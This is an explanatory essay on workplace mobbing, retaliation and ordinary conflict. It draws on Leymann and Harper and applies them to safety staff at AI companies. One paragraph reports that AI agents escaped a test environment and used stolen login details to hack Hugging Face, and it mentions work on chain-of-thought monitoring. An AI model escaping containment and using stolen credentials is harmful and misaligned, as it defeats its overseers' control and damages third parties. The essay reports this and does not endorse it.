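# Workplace mobbing and the treatment of safety staff at AI companies

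## What mobbing means and why it is asked about AI safety staff

Workplace mobbing is repeated hostile treatment of one employee by several others over months, which ends or threatens to end in that person's removal. The person treated this way is called the target, whether or not they were right in the dispute that came first. Much of the treatment is undramatic, such as not talking to the target, leaving them out of meetings or passing on rumours about them. Managers may add warnings and poor reviews.

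Suppose a researcher at an AI company warns that a new model is unsafe. Over the next few months, her colleagues stop talking to her. She gets a poor performance review and leaves soon afterwards. She might call this mobbing, and her lawyer might call it retaliation, which means harmful treatment of an employee for reporting something. Her manager might answer that her work had been weak for a year and that the team had grown tired of covering for it. Any of these accounts, or a mixture of them, could be true.

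Disputes of this kind now happen in public. In October 2026, three safety researchers accused OpenAI of dismissing them on pretexts, and the company replied that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Deciding whether any such case is mobbing requires distinguishing mobbing from related concepts.

### Mobbing, bullying, retaliation and conflict

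Writers define mobbing differently. The psychologist Heinz Leymann (1990), in *Mobbing and Psychological Terror at Workplaces*, required hostile acts almost every day for at least six months, but allowed that a single person might commit them. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Mobbing in the Workplace and an Overview of Adult Bullying* uses "mobbing" and "bullying" interchangeably, but notes that mobbing more often involves several people. It adds that mobbing is sometimes an institutional process in which many of those in authority try to force an employee out through excessive direction and documentation. The narrower usage, which reserves "mobbing" for acts by a group and "bullying" for acts by one person, suits AI companies better because the number of people taking part is one of the few things an outsider can hope to check.

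Some invented cases show the differences. In a case of mobbing, a data engineer gets a post that the rest of the team wanted for a friend. For nine months, five teammates meet the engineer's questions with silence, leave them off invitations and joke about their competence, until the engineer resigns. If the team were friendly and one manager belittled the engineer every week, it would be bullying by one person. Retaliation can be much quicker. An accountant tells the auditors about a false invoice, and the finance director finds out and cancels the accountant's promotion the next morning. In an ordinary conflict, two engineers might argue for a month over whether a test result justifies delaying a launch. Each has allies and gets a hearing, and they go on working together after one of them loses.

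The quarrelling engineers' situation differs from the unhappy newcomer's mainly in duration and the balance of power. Notelaers, Van der Heijden and colleagues (2018), in *Do Interpersonal Conflict, Aggression and Bullying at the Workplace Overlap?*, note that a conflict can be a single episode and can do some good, since moderate disagreement about a task may improve a group's decisions. They use "bullying" for treatment that persists and that the target cannot defend against. *Are you threatening me?*, a study of a questionnaire on escalating conflict, states explicitly that a bitter fight between people of equal power is not bullying.

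Ordinary conflict can turn into bullying, though. *The Relationship between Laissez-Faire Leadership and Cyberbullying at Work* describes an escalation model in which colleagues first disagree over how to do a task. If nobody handles the disagreement well, they start to focus on each other's personalities, and if that is also handled badly, bullying may follow. The early stages are hard to recognise. When Notelaers and colleagues analysed answers from 6,175 Belgian workers at 19 organisations, conflict and aggression clustered together statistically, separate from bullying. But workers with little exposure to any of the three saw them as mostly overlapping, and only those with more exposure reported them as distinct. The study used a convenience sample and compared different people at one time instead of following anyone through a case. Still, the results fit the idea that even the target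 may mistake the first weeks of mobbing for an ordinary quarrel.

Mobbing is defined by what people do and for how long, whereas retaliation is defined by why they do it. The distinction is not absolute, because Leymann's own description of mobbing includes a desire to punish the target or "get at a person", and some American definitions of bullying require intent to harm. Notelaers and colleagues found no European definition that explicitly requires it. Even where a definition requires intent, any grudge is enough, whereas retaliation must be motivated by the employee's report.

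US investigators break that motive into parts they can look for. The manual of OSHA, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces a number of whistleblower laws, lists four elements:

- the employee did something the law protects, such as reporting a hazard;
- the employer knew or suspected it;
- the employee suffered an adverse action;
- the protected act helped to cause that action.

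An adverse action is anything that could dissuade a reasonable employee from speaking up, and the manual's examples include isolating and ostracising an employee. Shunning a colleague by withholding conversation, meetings, information or work can therefore be retaliation, but only if it is serious enough to have that effect. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) illustrates the threshold in its 2016 guidance with an example from the Supreme Court. A supervisor who doesn't invite an employee to lunch has normally committed a petty slight, but excluding the employee from a weekly training lunch that helps with promotion might well deter a complaint.

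A case can therefore be mobbing, retaliation, both or neither. The data engineer's teammates mobbed someone who had reported nothing, and the finance director retaliated with a single act. The AI researcher suffered both if several colleagues excluded her for months because of her warning, but neither if they were merely busy and her review would have been just as poor without the warning.

### What safety staff do

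Safety staff are employees of an AI company whose job is to study, test for or reduce dangers from its models. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies from the three researchers in the OpenAI dispute, describes in some detail what each of them did there. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni both worked on whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Korbak also investigated why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni ran alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jasmine Wang helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use.

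Their counterparts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind do similar work, and staff of both companies helped write a position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring that the three had started before they joined OpenAI. Safety teams at these companies also test whether a model could give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, tied the safeguards a model should have to the results of such tests.

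Safety testing can delay a product. If a test shows that a model hides what it is doing, the company must either release it with a known fault or hold it back while staff retrain it, add safeguards and test again. A competitor may launch in the meantime. CNN (2026) reported on a series of departures from AI companies in February 2026 and saw in some of them a tension between researchers worried about safety and executives eager for revenue.

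Some staff want delay as a general policy. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced development so that safety work can catch up, and in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for it, NPR reported. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signatories from OpenAI. A researcher who argues for caution may therefore have many sympathetic colleagues, although signing a letter with hundreds of others is much safer than holding up a particular launch.

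People outside the companies depend on safety staff because the important evidence is on company computers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a hub for AI software (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The public learned more about the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved from a report by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had let them examine internal records, and Korbak was their technical point of contact. Even so, according to NPR, the groups called their own investigation "brief".

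Insiders also inform the public by resigning. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over fears of human extinction. Calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to that attention. Insiders seldom go public first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who speak out, reviewed six technology cases in which the whistleblower's name is known, and in all of them the person had tried internal channels first. Because all six cases became public, they can't show how often internal complaints succeed without publicity.

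How the companies treat these employees therefore affects what everyone else can find out. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, presents the OpenAI dismissals as evidence that letting AI companies regulate themselves is risky. OpenAI says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it remains committed to outside evaluation.

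Two features of safety work make later disputes hard to interpret. Safety staff are paid to raise concerns and do so regularly, so almost any dismissal of a safety researcher will come soon after the researcher has raised one. Talking to outside evaluators can also be either a duty or a breach of confidentiality, depending on what was shared and what the rules said about it.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

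When a safety researcher raises a concern and then leaves with a damaged reputation, there are three competing explanations, and we would expect different facts under each. The first is mobbing. The second is quick retaliatory dismissal, in which one or a few people with the power to fire the researcher do so soon after the report, usually under a pretext. The third is ordinary discipline or disagreement, in which the researcher broke a rule, did poor work or lost an argument, and would have left on the same terms without reporting anything.

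| What to look at | Mobbing | Quick retaliatory dismissal | Ordinary discipline or disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Months of repeated acts | Days or weeks from report to exit | Short after a serious breach, long where work is poor |
| Participants | Several colleagues, often joined later by managers | One or a few decision-makers | A manager and personnel staff, while other colleagues behave as before |
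| Order of events | Conflict, then hostility, then complaints about the target's work | Report first, fault-finding afterwards | Fault arises independently of the report, often with an earlier warning |
| Written record | Grows once the hostility begins, with many small faults | Thin, late or inconsistent | Specific, made at the time, consistent |
| Comparable colleagues | Others who raised the same concern may go unharmed | Others who broke the same rule but reported nothing keep their jobs | Anyone who broke the same rule gets a similar penalty |

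None of these observations, including duration, is decisive alone. Under OSHA's manual, a short gap between a report and a dismissal supports a finding of retaliation, especially if nothing happened in between that would justify the dismissal. But retaliation can also be slow. The EEOC cites a case in which a jury found that a hospital had dismissed a doctor because of a lawsuit filed five years earlier. So a long interval does not establish mobbing unless hostile acts continued throughout it.

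Participants are also hard to count because people avoid a colleague for different reasons. The reference publisher EBSCO notes in its account of mobbing that those who would like to defend the target may fear becoming targets themselves. To the target, a frightened colleague and a hostile one can look the same. Messages between colleagues would help distinguish the two, but outsiders rarely see these messages.

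The order of events is probably more informative, if someone can date them. In a hypothetical example from the EEOC, managers admit to being "mad" about an employee's discrimination complaint, but the employee still loses the retaliation claim because they had repeatedly broken safety rules and been warned about it before complaining. For AI safety staff, the useful date is when they raised the particular concern that annoyed someone, which may be hard to pick out from a year of routine ones.

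A written record can mislead, whether it seems to count against the employer or the target. Investigators may infer a pretext when an employer changes its stated reason, but the EEOC recognizes that the change may be innocent, as when new facts come to light. It also accepts that an employer may give a false reason to hide something merely embarrassing. The *Introduction to Mobbing* chapter observes that months of strain may have damaged the target's work by the time managers step in. A poor review is then accurate, but the mobbing is part of the reason the work declined.

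In an ordinary workplace, the strongest evidence is often how colleagues were treated. In another of the EEOC's invented cases, a shop fires a saleswoman for giving late notice of a shift swap, shortly after learning that she had backed a colleague's harassment claim. Other staff there commonly gave same-day notice without getting into trouble. At an AI company, there may be no comparable colleague. Only one person was the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and it is hard to say who else at OpenAI was in a similar position.

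*Organisational, work group related and personal causes of mobbing/bullying at work* compares two samples of mobbing victims with a control group and concludes that many cases have several causes and that one-sided explanations are probably wrong. US law also has to deal with mixed causes when an employee is dismissed after reporting a concern. Under the stricter of its main tests, the employee must show that the dismissal would not have happened without the report, though the report need not be the only cause. The Supreme Court illustrated this with a man already weakened by several diseases who is then poisoned. The poison caused his death if he would otherwise have lived. Under some whistleblower laws, the employee need only show that the report contributed to the decision in some way, although the employer can still escape liability with clear and convincing evidence that it would have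 done the same anyway. A researcher with a mediocre record and an irritated manager could therefore lose under the first test but win under the second on the same facts.

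## Leymann's account of how a group pushes a colleague out

The mobbing explanation rests largely on the work of Heinz Leymann, a German-born psychologist who began studying hostility among Swedish employees in 1982. He borrowed the word "mobbing" from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who had used it for small animals that band together to threaten a larger one. A Swedish doctor had already applied it to groups of children attacking another child. In *El Contenido y Desarrollo del Mobbing en el Trabajo*, the Spanish translation of an overview article, Leymann (1996) explains that he avoided "bullying" because the word suggests physical aggression. He found that adults at work were seldom violent and were more likely to isolate a colleague, often very discreetly.

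### Ordinary acts, repeated for months

Leymann's 1996 article defines mobbing as systematic hostile and unethical communication, usually against one person, who ends up helpless and unable to defend themselves. It keeps the six-month minimum of his 1990 definition but replaces "almost every day" with at least once a week. In places the article still describes the attacks as almost daily, so the weekly figure is best read as the minimum for counting a case in a survey.

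Frequency and duration matter so much because many of the acts are ordinary, such as interrupting a colleague or forgetting to reply. Leymann says that mobbing and conflict may involve the same acts, and that they differ in how often the acts happen and how long they continue. He identified 45 acts from more than 300 interviews in the 1980s, according to *Leymann inventory of psychological terror (LIPT)* (Langevin, François and colleagues, 2012), a French review of the questionnaire he built on the list. The table gives his five groups, with the number of acts that Langevin and colleagues count in a German edition. A few examples come from a German summary, *Psychoterror hat viele Gesichter* (2017).

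| What the acts attack | Acts | Examples | Kind of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 11 | Managers give the target no chance to speak; colleagues constantly interrupt, threaten or give disparaging looks | Mostly open hostility; shunning where others refuse to listen |
| Social contact | 5 | Colleagues stop talking to the target; managers forbid them to, or move the target to a distant room | Shunning |
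| Reputation | 15 | Colleagues gossip, or mock the target's disability, origins or way of speaking | Rumour and ridicule |
| Work | 7 | Managers assign meaningless tasks, or none at all | Degraded work; withholding all work is also shunning |
| Health | 7 | Managers assign dangerous tasks; colleagues threaten, hit or sexually harass the target | Physical danger |

An employee counts as a target if they report even one of the 45 acts happening weekly for six months. Some summaries of the questionnaire give the minimum as a year, probably because they confuse it with the period the questionnaire asks about. Langevin and colleagues and Steffgen (2016), in *Luxembourg Workplace Mobbing Scale*, both point out that this period is the previous 12 months.

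The rule has some odd results. It includes an employee whose teammates gossip about them every Friday for half a year but excludes one who endures daily threats for five months and then resigns. It also excludes a safety researcher whose company dismissed them ten weeks after they raised a concern, however many colleagues turned hostile, unless the hostility began well before the concern.

### How a quarrel becomes a personnel case

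Leymann divides the process into four phases and illustrates them with Leif, a Danish repairman at a large factory in Norway.

The process starts with a conflict, most often about work. Leif was skilled and well paid, and Leymann attributes the trouble to envy of his wages, though he doesn't say how he established this. The visible part of the conflict was his workmates making fun of his Danish accent. This phase may be short, and it is not yet mobbing. Sometimes nobody can predict who the target will be, because both sides attack each other until one gains the upper hand.

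The second phase is stigmatising. One day Leif lost his temper, thumped the table and demanded that the jokes stop, and his workmates responded by making more. They also began sending him to repair working machines. Many workers and foremen didn't know about the trick, so they saw a repairman who kept turning up for no reason, and he became known as "The Mad Dane". More and more of his workmates joined in.

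The third phase began when management stepped in. Leif's superiors saw an aggressive man who did little useful work, and they reprimanded him. After his anxiety led to physical symptoms and sick leave, they moved him to a less skilled job without discussing his problems with him. They wanted to put him where he could do less damage.

The last phase is expulsion. Leif's sick leaves grew longer and he lost his job. He couldn't find another because his medical history showed in his applications. In Scandinavia, expulsion could also mean keeping someone on the payroll with nothing to do, or sending them for psychiatric treatment. Leymann notes that personnel departments usually phoned each other about applicants.

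In the third phase, managers treat the damage done to the target as evidence against them. Leif really had become angry and unproductive, but his managers mistook the cause because they had missed the preceding months and relied on his workmates' account. In the 1996 article, Leymann attributes this to an error well known in social psychology, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation. Managers have an additional reason to make this error. They are responsible for the working environment, so blaming the target's personality lets them avoid blame themselves.

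His other main case shows managers making matters worse at an earlier stage. A large prison hired Eva to run its kitchen more cheaply and serve healthier food, but nobody told the six cooks about the plan. They assumed the changes were Eva's idea. They gossiped about her, ignored her instructions and held her son's mental disability against her. Eva asked senior managers several times for a written description of her responsibilities, and they took the requests as insubordination. The cooks concluded that management was on their side. After a senior manager overheard one of the daily quarrels, her superiors called her to a meeting that resembled a tribunal, criticised her harshly and gave her no chance to explain. They ordered her to take sick leave, and the prison's doctor approved it. She lost the job after more than two years on leave and never found another.

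According to Leymann, targets typically feel that someone has violated their rights and fight for redress, and psychiatrists frequently mistake this for paranoia. He reports several cases in which targets were held in psychiatric hospitals against their will because of this misdiagnosis.

An angry employee, failing work and complaints from colleagues are also what one would expect if the employee had been the problem from the start. Leymann's account explains how a false picture could arise, but a manager who sees only the later events can't use it to tell whether the picture is false. Older evidence can help. Leif's previous employers had found him a good worker and given him good references, which makes a lifelong defect of character less likely, though it doesn't rule out that he behaved badly at this factory.

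Stadler (2003), in *Mobbing am Arbeitsplatz*, a guide from a Bavarian state health office, says that a study by the German psychologists Knorz and Zapf largely confirmed the sequence of phases. But researchers who start with people already harmed will miss the quarrels that died down. Strandmark, in *Workplace Bullying and Harassment in Sweden*, describes an interview study in which power struggles at work often turned into persistent bullying but sometimes faded. The phases therefore describe how some employees came to be expelled, but are of very little use for judging how likely a given conflict is to end that way.

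The phases may also run differently outside Scandinavia. Leymann expected the first two to look similar everywhere, while labour law and social security would shape the other two. Most employment in the United States is at will, so an employer may dismiss someone at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. An American manager who comes to share a team's dislike of a colleague has less need to push that person out through two years of sick leave. The same hostility could end in dismissal within weeks, before reaching Leymann's six-month threshold.

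### What the Swedish survey found

Leymann's best figures come from interviews with a representative sample of about 2,400 Swedish employees. Of these, 3.5% met his definition, with a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points. In a workforce of 4.4 million, that amounted to 154,000 people. The average case had lasted 15 months, according to *Mobbing*, a German review of the research (Zapf, 2000). A Norwegian study found an average of 18 months. Zapf's own studies, which recruited targets mainly through newspaper advertisements and self-help groups, found an average of more than three years, presumably because people with the worst experiences are the most likely to respond. The definition also raises the averages because it excludes cases shorter than six months.

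Leymann also estimated that 120,000 people became targets each year and that one employee in four would be a target at some time in a 30-year career. The two estimates are hard to reconcile. If 2.7% of the workforce became targets every year, there would be about 0.8 cases per employee over 30 years. If only a quarter of employees were affected, each of them would have to be targeted about three times. A representative German survey published in 2002, which Stadler summarises, estimated that one person in nine is a target at least once in their working life.

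In Leymann's survey, about a third of the targets had a single attacker, and slightly more than 40% had two to four. An entire team very rarely harassed one person. If mobbing requires a group, about a third of his cases don't count, and the prevalence falls from 3.5% to a little over 2%. He also found signs that a considerable number of bystanders knew about the harassment and did nothing, and he wanted future research to focus on them because they might be able to stop it.

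Studies disagree more about the attackers' rank. Stadler cites Leymann's finding that subordinates attacked a superior, as Eva's cooks did, in only 9% of cases. In the rest, the attackers were superiors or colleagues of the same rank. But Zapf reports that superiors took part in more than half of the cases in every European study except Leymann's, and in more than 70% in German-speaking countries. In the German survey of 2002, superiors acted alone in almost 40% of cases and together with colleagues in more than 10%.

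Leymann describes managers who arrive late, know little and adopt the prejudices of a group. If a superior is usually among the attackers, however, that superior may be using the official intervention to continue the attack. The anthropologist Janice Harper later gave leaders a larger part in starting the process in her account. For a safety researcher at an AI company, it makes a practical difference whether the manager who writes the poor review was misled by the team or had turned the team against the researcher.

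### Why he blamed the workplace

In 1990 Leymann wrote that nobody knew the real reason for mobbing. By 1996 he had analyses of about 800 cases, and in all of them he saw very badly organised work and managers who were either helpless or uninterested. Education workers made up 14.1% of the targets in his survey but 6.5% of the workforce, although the numbers were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Patients at a Swedish clinic for mobbing targets came disproportionately from schools, hospitals, childcare and religious organisations.

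Leymann used hospitals to illustrate this. A nurse takes orders from doctors, who decide on the treatment, and from senior nurses, who are responsible for carrying it out. Many of the nurses he interviewed did not know who their boss was. When there are too few staff, one nurse may take charge of the others without the authority to do so, because otherwise the work would not get done. The others may resent it, and there is no rule for deciding who is right. The problem with how work is organised then turns into dislike between two people.

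Leymann held that a supervisor has a duty to stop the conflict at that point, and that supervisors commonly fail by taking a side and joining in, or by denying that there is a conflict and giving it time to get worse. He thought it pointless to blame anyone's personality once a conflict had gone that far, because a workplace has rules of conduct and somebody is paid to enforce them. He also argued that prolonged mobbing can cause a post-traumatic disorder that changes the target's personality. A psychiatrist who meets the target afterwards may then mistake the change for a trait the target had before the mobbing.

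Other studies give Leymann's view some support. *Mobbing i arbeidslivet* (Einarsen, Glasø and Nielsen, 2008), a review of the research, concludes that bullying is closely related to the immediate superior's leadership style and to the working environment. In the German survey that Stadler describes, nearly two thirds of the targets' workplaces had had earlier cases, and in three cases out of five there were other targets at the same time, which would be unlikely if the cause lay in each target's character.

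Leymann's evidence does not fully support his conclusion, though. He reports no comparison with workplaces where nobody had been mobbed, and many of those may have confused lines of command and managers who avoid quarrels too. Bad working conditions may also partly result from mobbing. Zapf observes that colleagues who stop passing information to someone will cause that person all sorts of problems at work.

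Zapf also disagrees with Leymann about the targets. Leymann vehemently denied that their personalities had any connection with mobbing, but several studies have linked mobbing to anxiety and low self-esteem. One found that targets had weaker social skills than other people but were more conscientious and more willing to work hard. Most of these studies can't show whether the traits or the mobbing came first, and an anxious target may have been calm before the mobbing began. Zapf concludes that some targets bear no blame while others contributed a good deal.

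Leymann's own data do show that some people were targeted more often than others. At one non-profit organisation, 22% of disabled employees were targets, compared with 4% of the others, and male kindergarten teachers were affected about twice as often as female ones. Being disabled or male makes someone stand out in these settings, but it is not a fault of character. Similarly, in Strandmark's interview study, people who described themselves as strong, competent and driven felt that they did not fit their group's norms and that their colleagues saw them as a threat. An employee who keeps objecting to a product that everyone else wants to launch might stand out in the same way, although none of these studies looked at such people.

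### How the numbers depend on the questions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the targets. Zapf notes that data from the attackers is extremely difficult to get, and a questionnaire can't establish whether colleagues excluded someone deliberately or were merely busy. Employees' views of whether they are targets can also differ from their questionnaire results. Langevin and colleagues report that French researchers gave Leymann's questionnaire to 7,694 employees and also asked them whether they considered themselves targets. Only 40% of those who answered yes met his threshold, while 97% of those who answered no fell short of it.

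The two measures behind those percentages often disagree about who is a target. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 employees call themselves targets, and that 40 of them meet the questionnaire's threshold, as do 27 of the other 900. The questionnaire would identify 67 targets, including 27 who do not think they are targets, and would exclude 60 people who think they are. Neither answer is obviously correct. Leymann wrote in 1990 that he had validated the questionnaire, but Langevin and colleagues found little published information about how the original was developed and tested, perhaps because most of his work never appeared in English.

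The choice of cut-off changes the figures even more. Steffgen names the revised Negative Acts Questionnaire, developed by Ståle Einarsen and colleagues in Norway, as the other most widely used instrument. It too asks about particular acts without requiring people to call themselves bullied. Strandmark describes a study that used it with 1,550 employees of Swedish hospitals and municipalities. With a cut-off of one negative act a week, 18.5% counted as bullied, compared with 6.8% when the cut-off was two. Only 4% said that they were bullied. Requiring a second weekly act reduced the figure from 14.3% to 6.2% in a representative Norwegian sample, and from 16% to 2% among Danish hospital staff.

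Leymann claimed that people either are victims of mobbing or are not, with hardly anyone in between. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the number of people counted as victims falls by more than half when researchers require one more act a week. The six-month rule has a similar weakness. Leymann wanted the definition to mark the point at which treatment begins to make people ill, but there is no reason to think that everyone reaches that point at the same time. The rule is still useful for excluding brief quarrels, as long as nobody treats six months as a natural boundary.

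Leymann's estimate of suicides deserves the least confidence. In 1990 he wrote that mobbing lay in the background of 100 to 300 Swedish suicides a year, or about 10% to 15% of the total. The 1996 article cites the same study, from 1987, for a range of 10% to 20%, and a few pages later for one in 15 to one in six. Sweden had about 1,800 suicides a year, so 100 to 300 would be 6% to 17%. Leymann called the study preliminary, and a history of mobbing does not show that mobbing caused a death. There is much better evidence that targets suffer serious harm. In the French data, they were about five times as likely as other employees to have taken more than eight days off sick or been in hospital for depression, anxiety or another mental disorder.

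For *Wie häufig ist Mobbing am Arbeitsplatz in Deutschland?* (2025), Löbner, Welzel and colleagues telephoned a representative sample of 5,015 German employees between August 2023 and January 2024. They counted people as targets if they had felt unjustly criticised, harassed or shown up in front of others at least once a week in the previous six months. By this measure, 6.5% of all employees and 11.4% of younger employees were targets. The German survey of 2002 found 2.7%, but results depend so much on the wording that the two figures are not good evidence that mobbing has more than doubled. Few surveys cover workers similar to AI company staff. Strandmark cites an official Swedish survey from 2011 in which 5% of data specialists reported bullying, compared with 17% of hotel and office cleaners. That survey used a single question about bullying and did not measure its intensity.

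Löbner and colleagues also asked about particular acts, and the answers show that a single act is weak evidence that someone is a target. Among targets, 39.6% said that at least once a week someone failed to respond when they tried to speak to them, compared with 7.0% of non-targets. For having important duties taken away that often, the figures were 16.1% and 1.9%. Being ignored is much more common among targets, but non-targets far outnumber them. In a company of 1,000 employees with the same proportions, about 26 targets and 65 non-targets would be ignored at least once a week.

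## Harper's account of leaders, accusations and limited exit

Janice Harper's *Just Us Justice* (2010), an essay for targets of mobbing, describes a process that begins when someone with authority wants a person gone. In Leymann's account, by contrast, managers usually get involved late and believe what a hostile team tells them. Harper, who has studied warfare and organisational cultures, wrote the essay soon after losing her own job at the University of Tennessee.

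Harper reserves "bullying" for aggression by one person or a few. In an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, she describes mobbing as a larger campaign in which someone in power identifies a person to eliminate, asks others for negative feedback about them and encourages gossip. Harper explains in *Bullying and Mobbing in Group Settings* that this leader can be anyone with influence over the group, not only a manager. Her definitions set no minimum number of acts or months, so she could count a ten-week campaign as mobbing where Leymann would not.

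### How a leader's wish becomes the group's opinion

When two employees accuse each other of bullying, each can collect complaints from colleagues and take them to senior management. Harper expects the one with less power to lose, whoever behaved worse. A leader who wants to remove someone has to convince colleagues that the person is undesirably different and to blame for the conflict. It also helps if colleagues fear the target and if the target has few friends left.

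Harper's most detailed passage describes how a manager wins over one of the target's friends. The two meet about something else, or by chance in a corridor. The manager says that he respects the friendship, and that it must be hard to listen to so much complaining. The friend does find it hard, and agrees. The manager remarks that the target has many virtues but has never been happy here and might do better elsewhere. Then he praises the friend's latest report. The friend leaves relieved and a little guilty, and doesn't mention the conversation to the target.

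Other colleagues have similar conversations. They discuss the target's "unhappiness" and look for examples of it, which become exaggerated as people repeat them. Eventually they remember the target as someone who was always difficult. The target hears none of this but notices that people are keeping their distance. Meanwhile, managers take away the target's duties, open investigations whose conclusions they have already chosen, and build a file of faults. Confidentiality makes the gossip worse, since everyone knows there is an investigation but nobody knows what it found. The target becomes anxious and angry, and the managers look calm and reasonable by comparison.

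Nothing the manager said to the friend was obviously improper. A manager who sincerely believed that an employee was in the wrong job might say the same things, so even a recording would not show whether this manager was sincere. The dates of the conversations and complaints would be more useful. If Harper is right, the leader's conversations come before most of the colleagues' complaints, whereas in Leymann's phases the colleagues' hostility comes first.

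Zapf's finding that superiors often take part supports some of Harper's account. But a superior who takes part may have joined a quarrel that others started, and the studies he reviewed don't show who first wanted the target gone. Some cases clearly began without a leader wanting the target gone. In the prison kitchen Leymann described, the cooks turned on Eva because of changes her superiors had hired her to make.

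### Why decent colleagues take part

Harper thinks that nearly anyone will join in mobbing under the right conditions. Colleagues want to help the target, but they also want to keep their own jobs, and most put their jobs first. In HuffPost's *What the Stanford Prison Experiment Can Teach Us About the Workplace*, she attributes what happens next to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Colleagues can't undo having abandoned the target, so they change their beliefs and decide that the target deserved it.

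The first action is usually what Harper calls a "small betrayal", such as repeating a rumour or withholding information that would have helped the target. The colleague feels guilty and then angry. Being angry with the leader is dangerous, so the colleague blames the target, without whom there would have been nothing to feel guilty about. The next betrayal is easier. After several, the colleague has a new reason to want the target gone, because a target who stays may find out about the betrayals.

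Harper considers a target's close friends the most dangerous, because they know the most about the target and are worn out from listening to the target's troubles. She says managers also have the most to gain from winning them over, particularly if the target might sue for discrimination and the friend belongs to the same group as the target. Harper tells readers she can "guarantee" that the people closest to them will turn on them in almost every case, but she gives no count of cases to support this.

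Harper's evidence comes mostly from other fields. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, published in 1963, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they falsely believed were electric shocks. In Philip Zimbardo's 1971 prison experiment, volunteers played guards and prisoners, and some guards became cruel. Harper admits that the participants were not friends or colleagues, and turns to Jane Elliott, a teacher who in 1968 told her third-grade class that children with one eye colour were better than those with the other. The children began abusing their classmates almost immediately, and behaved worse at break, when Elliott was not there.

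These studies make it plausible that authority can turn ordinary people against someone, but Harper overstates what they found. She writes that participants showed little remorse and would not stop until someone made them. In Milgram's 1963 experiment, 14 of the 40 participants refused to finish, and many sweated and trembled. The researcher Thibault Le Texier later found in the prison experiment's records that its organisers had coached the guards. Elliott's exercise was a lesson for eight-year-olds, with no comparison class. None of these studies shows how often office workers abandon a friend over months.

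Harper also draws heavily on the study of genocide. She says the violence is not comparable, but the social and psychological processes are "nearly identical". Among the conditions that make genocide possible, she lists economic instability, precarious leadership and a vision of a more unified nation, and she concedes that these could describe almost any society at any time. Her list for workplaces is similarly broad. Rapid change, newcomers and competition for a few senior posts are common in growing companies, including AI companies, so they do little to predict where mobbing will occur.

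### Why a complaint can speed things up

Targets usually want to prove they are right. Harper thinks trying to do so backfires, because the more evidence a target presents, the more firmly the group rejects it. To accept it, colleagues who have shunned the target would have to admit that they had treated an innocent person badly. The target's anger also seems to confirm that the target is a threat. A formal complaint leads to interviews, in which colleagues who had stayed out of the dispute must talk about the target to an employer they depend on.

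Harper thinks a threat to sue is no better. She argues that managers dislike lawsuits but don't fear them, because they seldom pay for them personally. In a HuffPost article on suing an employer, she writes that a manager can even gain by finding witnesses against the employee. She also warns there that employers can keep retaliating, often legally, after an employee sues. In a list of objections that HuffPost published in December 2011, Harper therefore blames some standard advice to targets for turning bullying by one person into mobbing. She advises targets to keep records quietly, look for another job and leave early.

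Some independent evidence suggests that people who report wrongdoing encounter the treatment Harper describes. Whistleblower Network News reports on a checklist by Garrick and Buck, both former whistleblowers, that divides retaliation into nine categories, including mobbing, shunning and counter-accusations. The checklist doesn't show that complaining harder makes retaliation worse, though. People probably complain more when they are treated worse, so complaints and mistreatment would increase together even if complaints had no effect. Harper coaches targets, and employees whose complaints succeeded have little reason to seek her help.

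Part of Harper's account is also very hard to disprove. She warns that when hostility suddenly stops and everyone is reassuring, a new attack may be under way out of sight. A target who believes this can treat both coldness and kindness as evidence of mobbing. Harper recognises this danger, saying that targets often become suspicious of innocent behaviour and that such suspicion is hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to real hostility.

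Her advice is also awkward for safety staff at AI companies, because raising concerns is an important part of a safety researcher's job. An accountant who has reported one false invoice, by contrast, can stop talking about it and go on doing accounts.

### Hard to dismiss, or hard to leave

Harper says mobbing is common in groups that the target can't easily leave and that can't easily dismiss the target. This is Harper's explanation for why a leader would resort to mobbing instead of simply dismissing someone.

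Tenure, a union or a contract can prevent the employer from dismissing the person. Harper adds that the risk of a lawsuit can have a similar effect, for example when the person is a whistleblower, has reported harassment, or is a woman in a mostly male workforce. The employer would then rather have the person resign, and can encourage this by making the job miserable.

The employee may also find it hard to leave. There may be few comparable jobs nearby, and taking one elsewhere may mean moving a family. An employee who stays may tolerate the misery or complain to senior management, and Harper expects the employer to respond by increasing the pressure.

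Universities often have both barriers, because a tenured professor is difficult to remove and may not find another post within hundreds of miles. Other workplaces may have only one barrier, or neither, and the two parts of the claim then have different consequences.

| | Leaving is cheap | Leaving is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal is easy | Little mobbing, because either side can end the dispute quickly | The employer's position predicts quick dismissal; the employee's position allows long mobbing |
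| Dismissal is hard | Pressure to resign, which soon succeeds | Long mobbing, with repeated investigations and a growing file |

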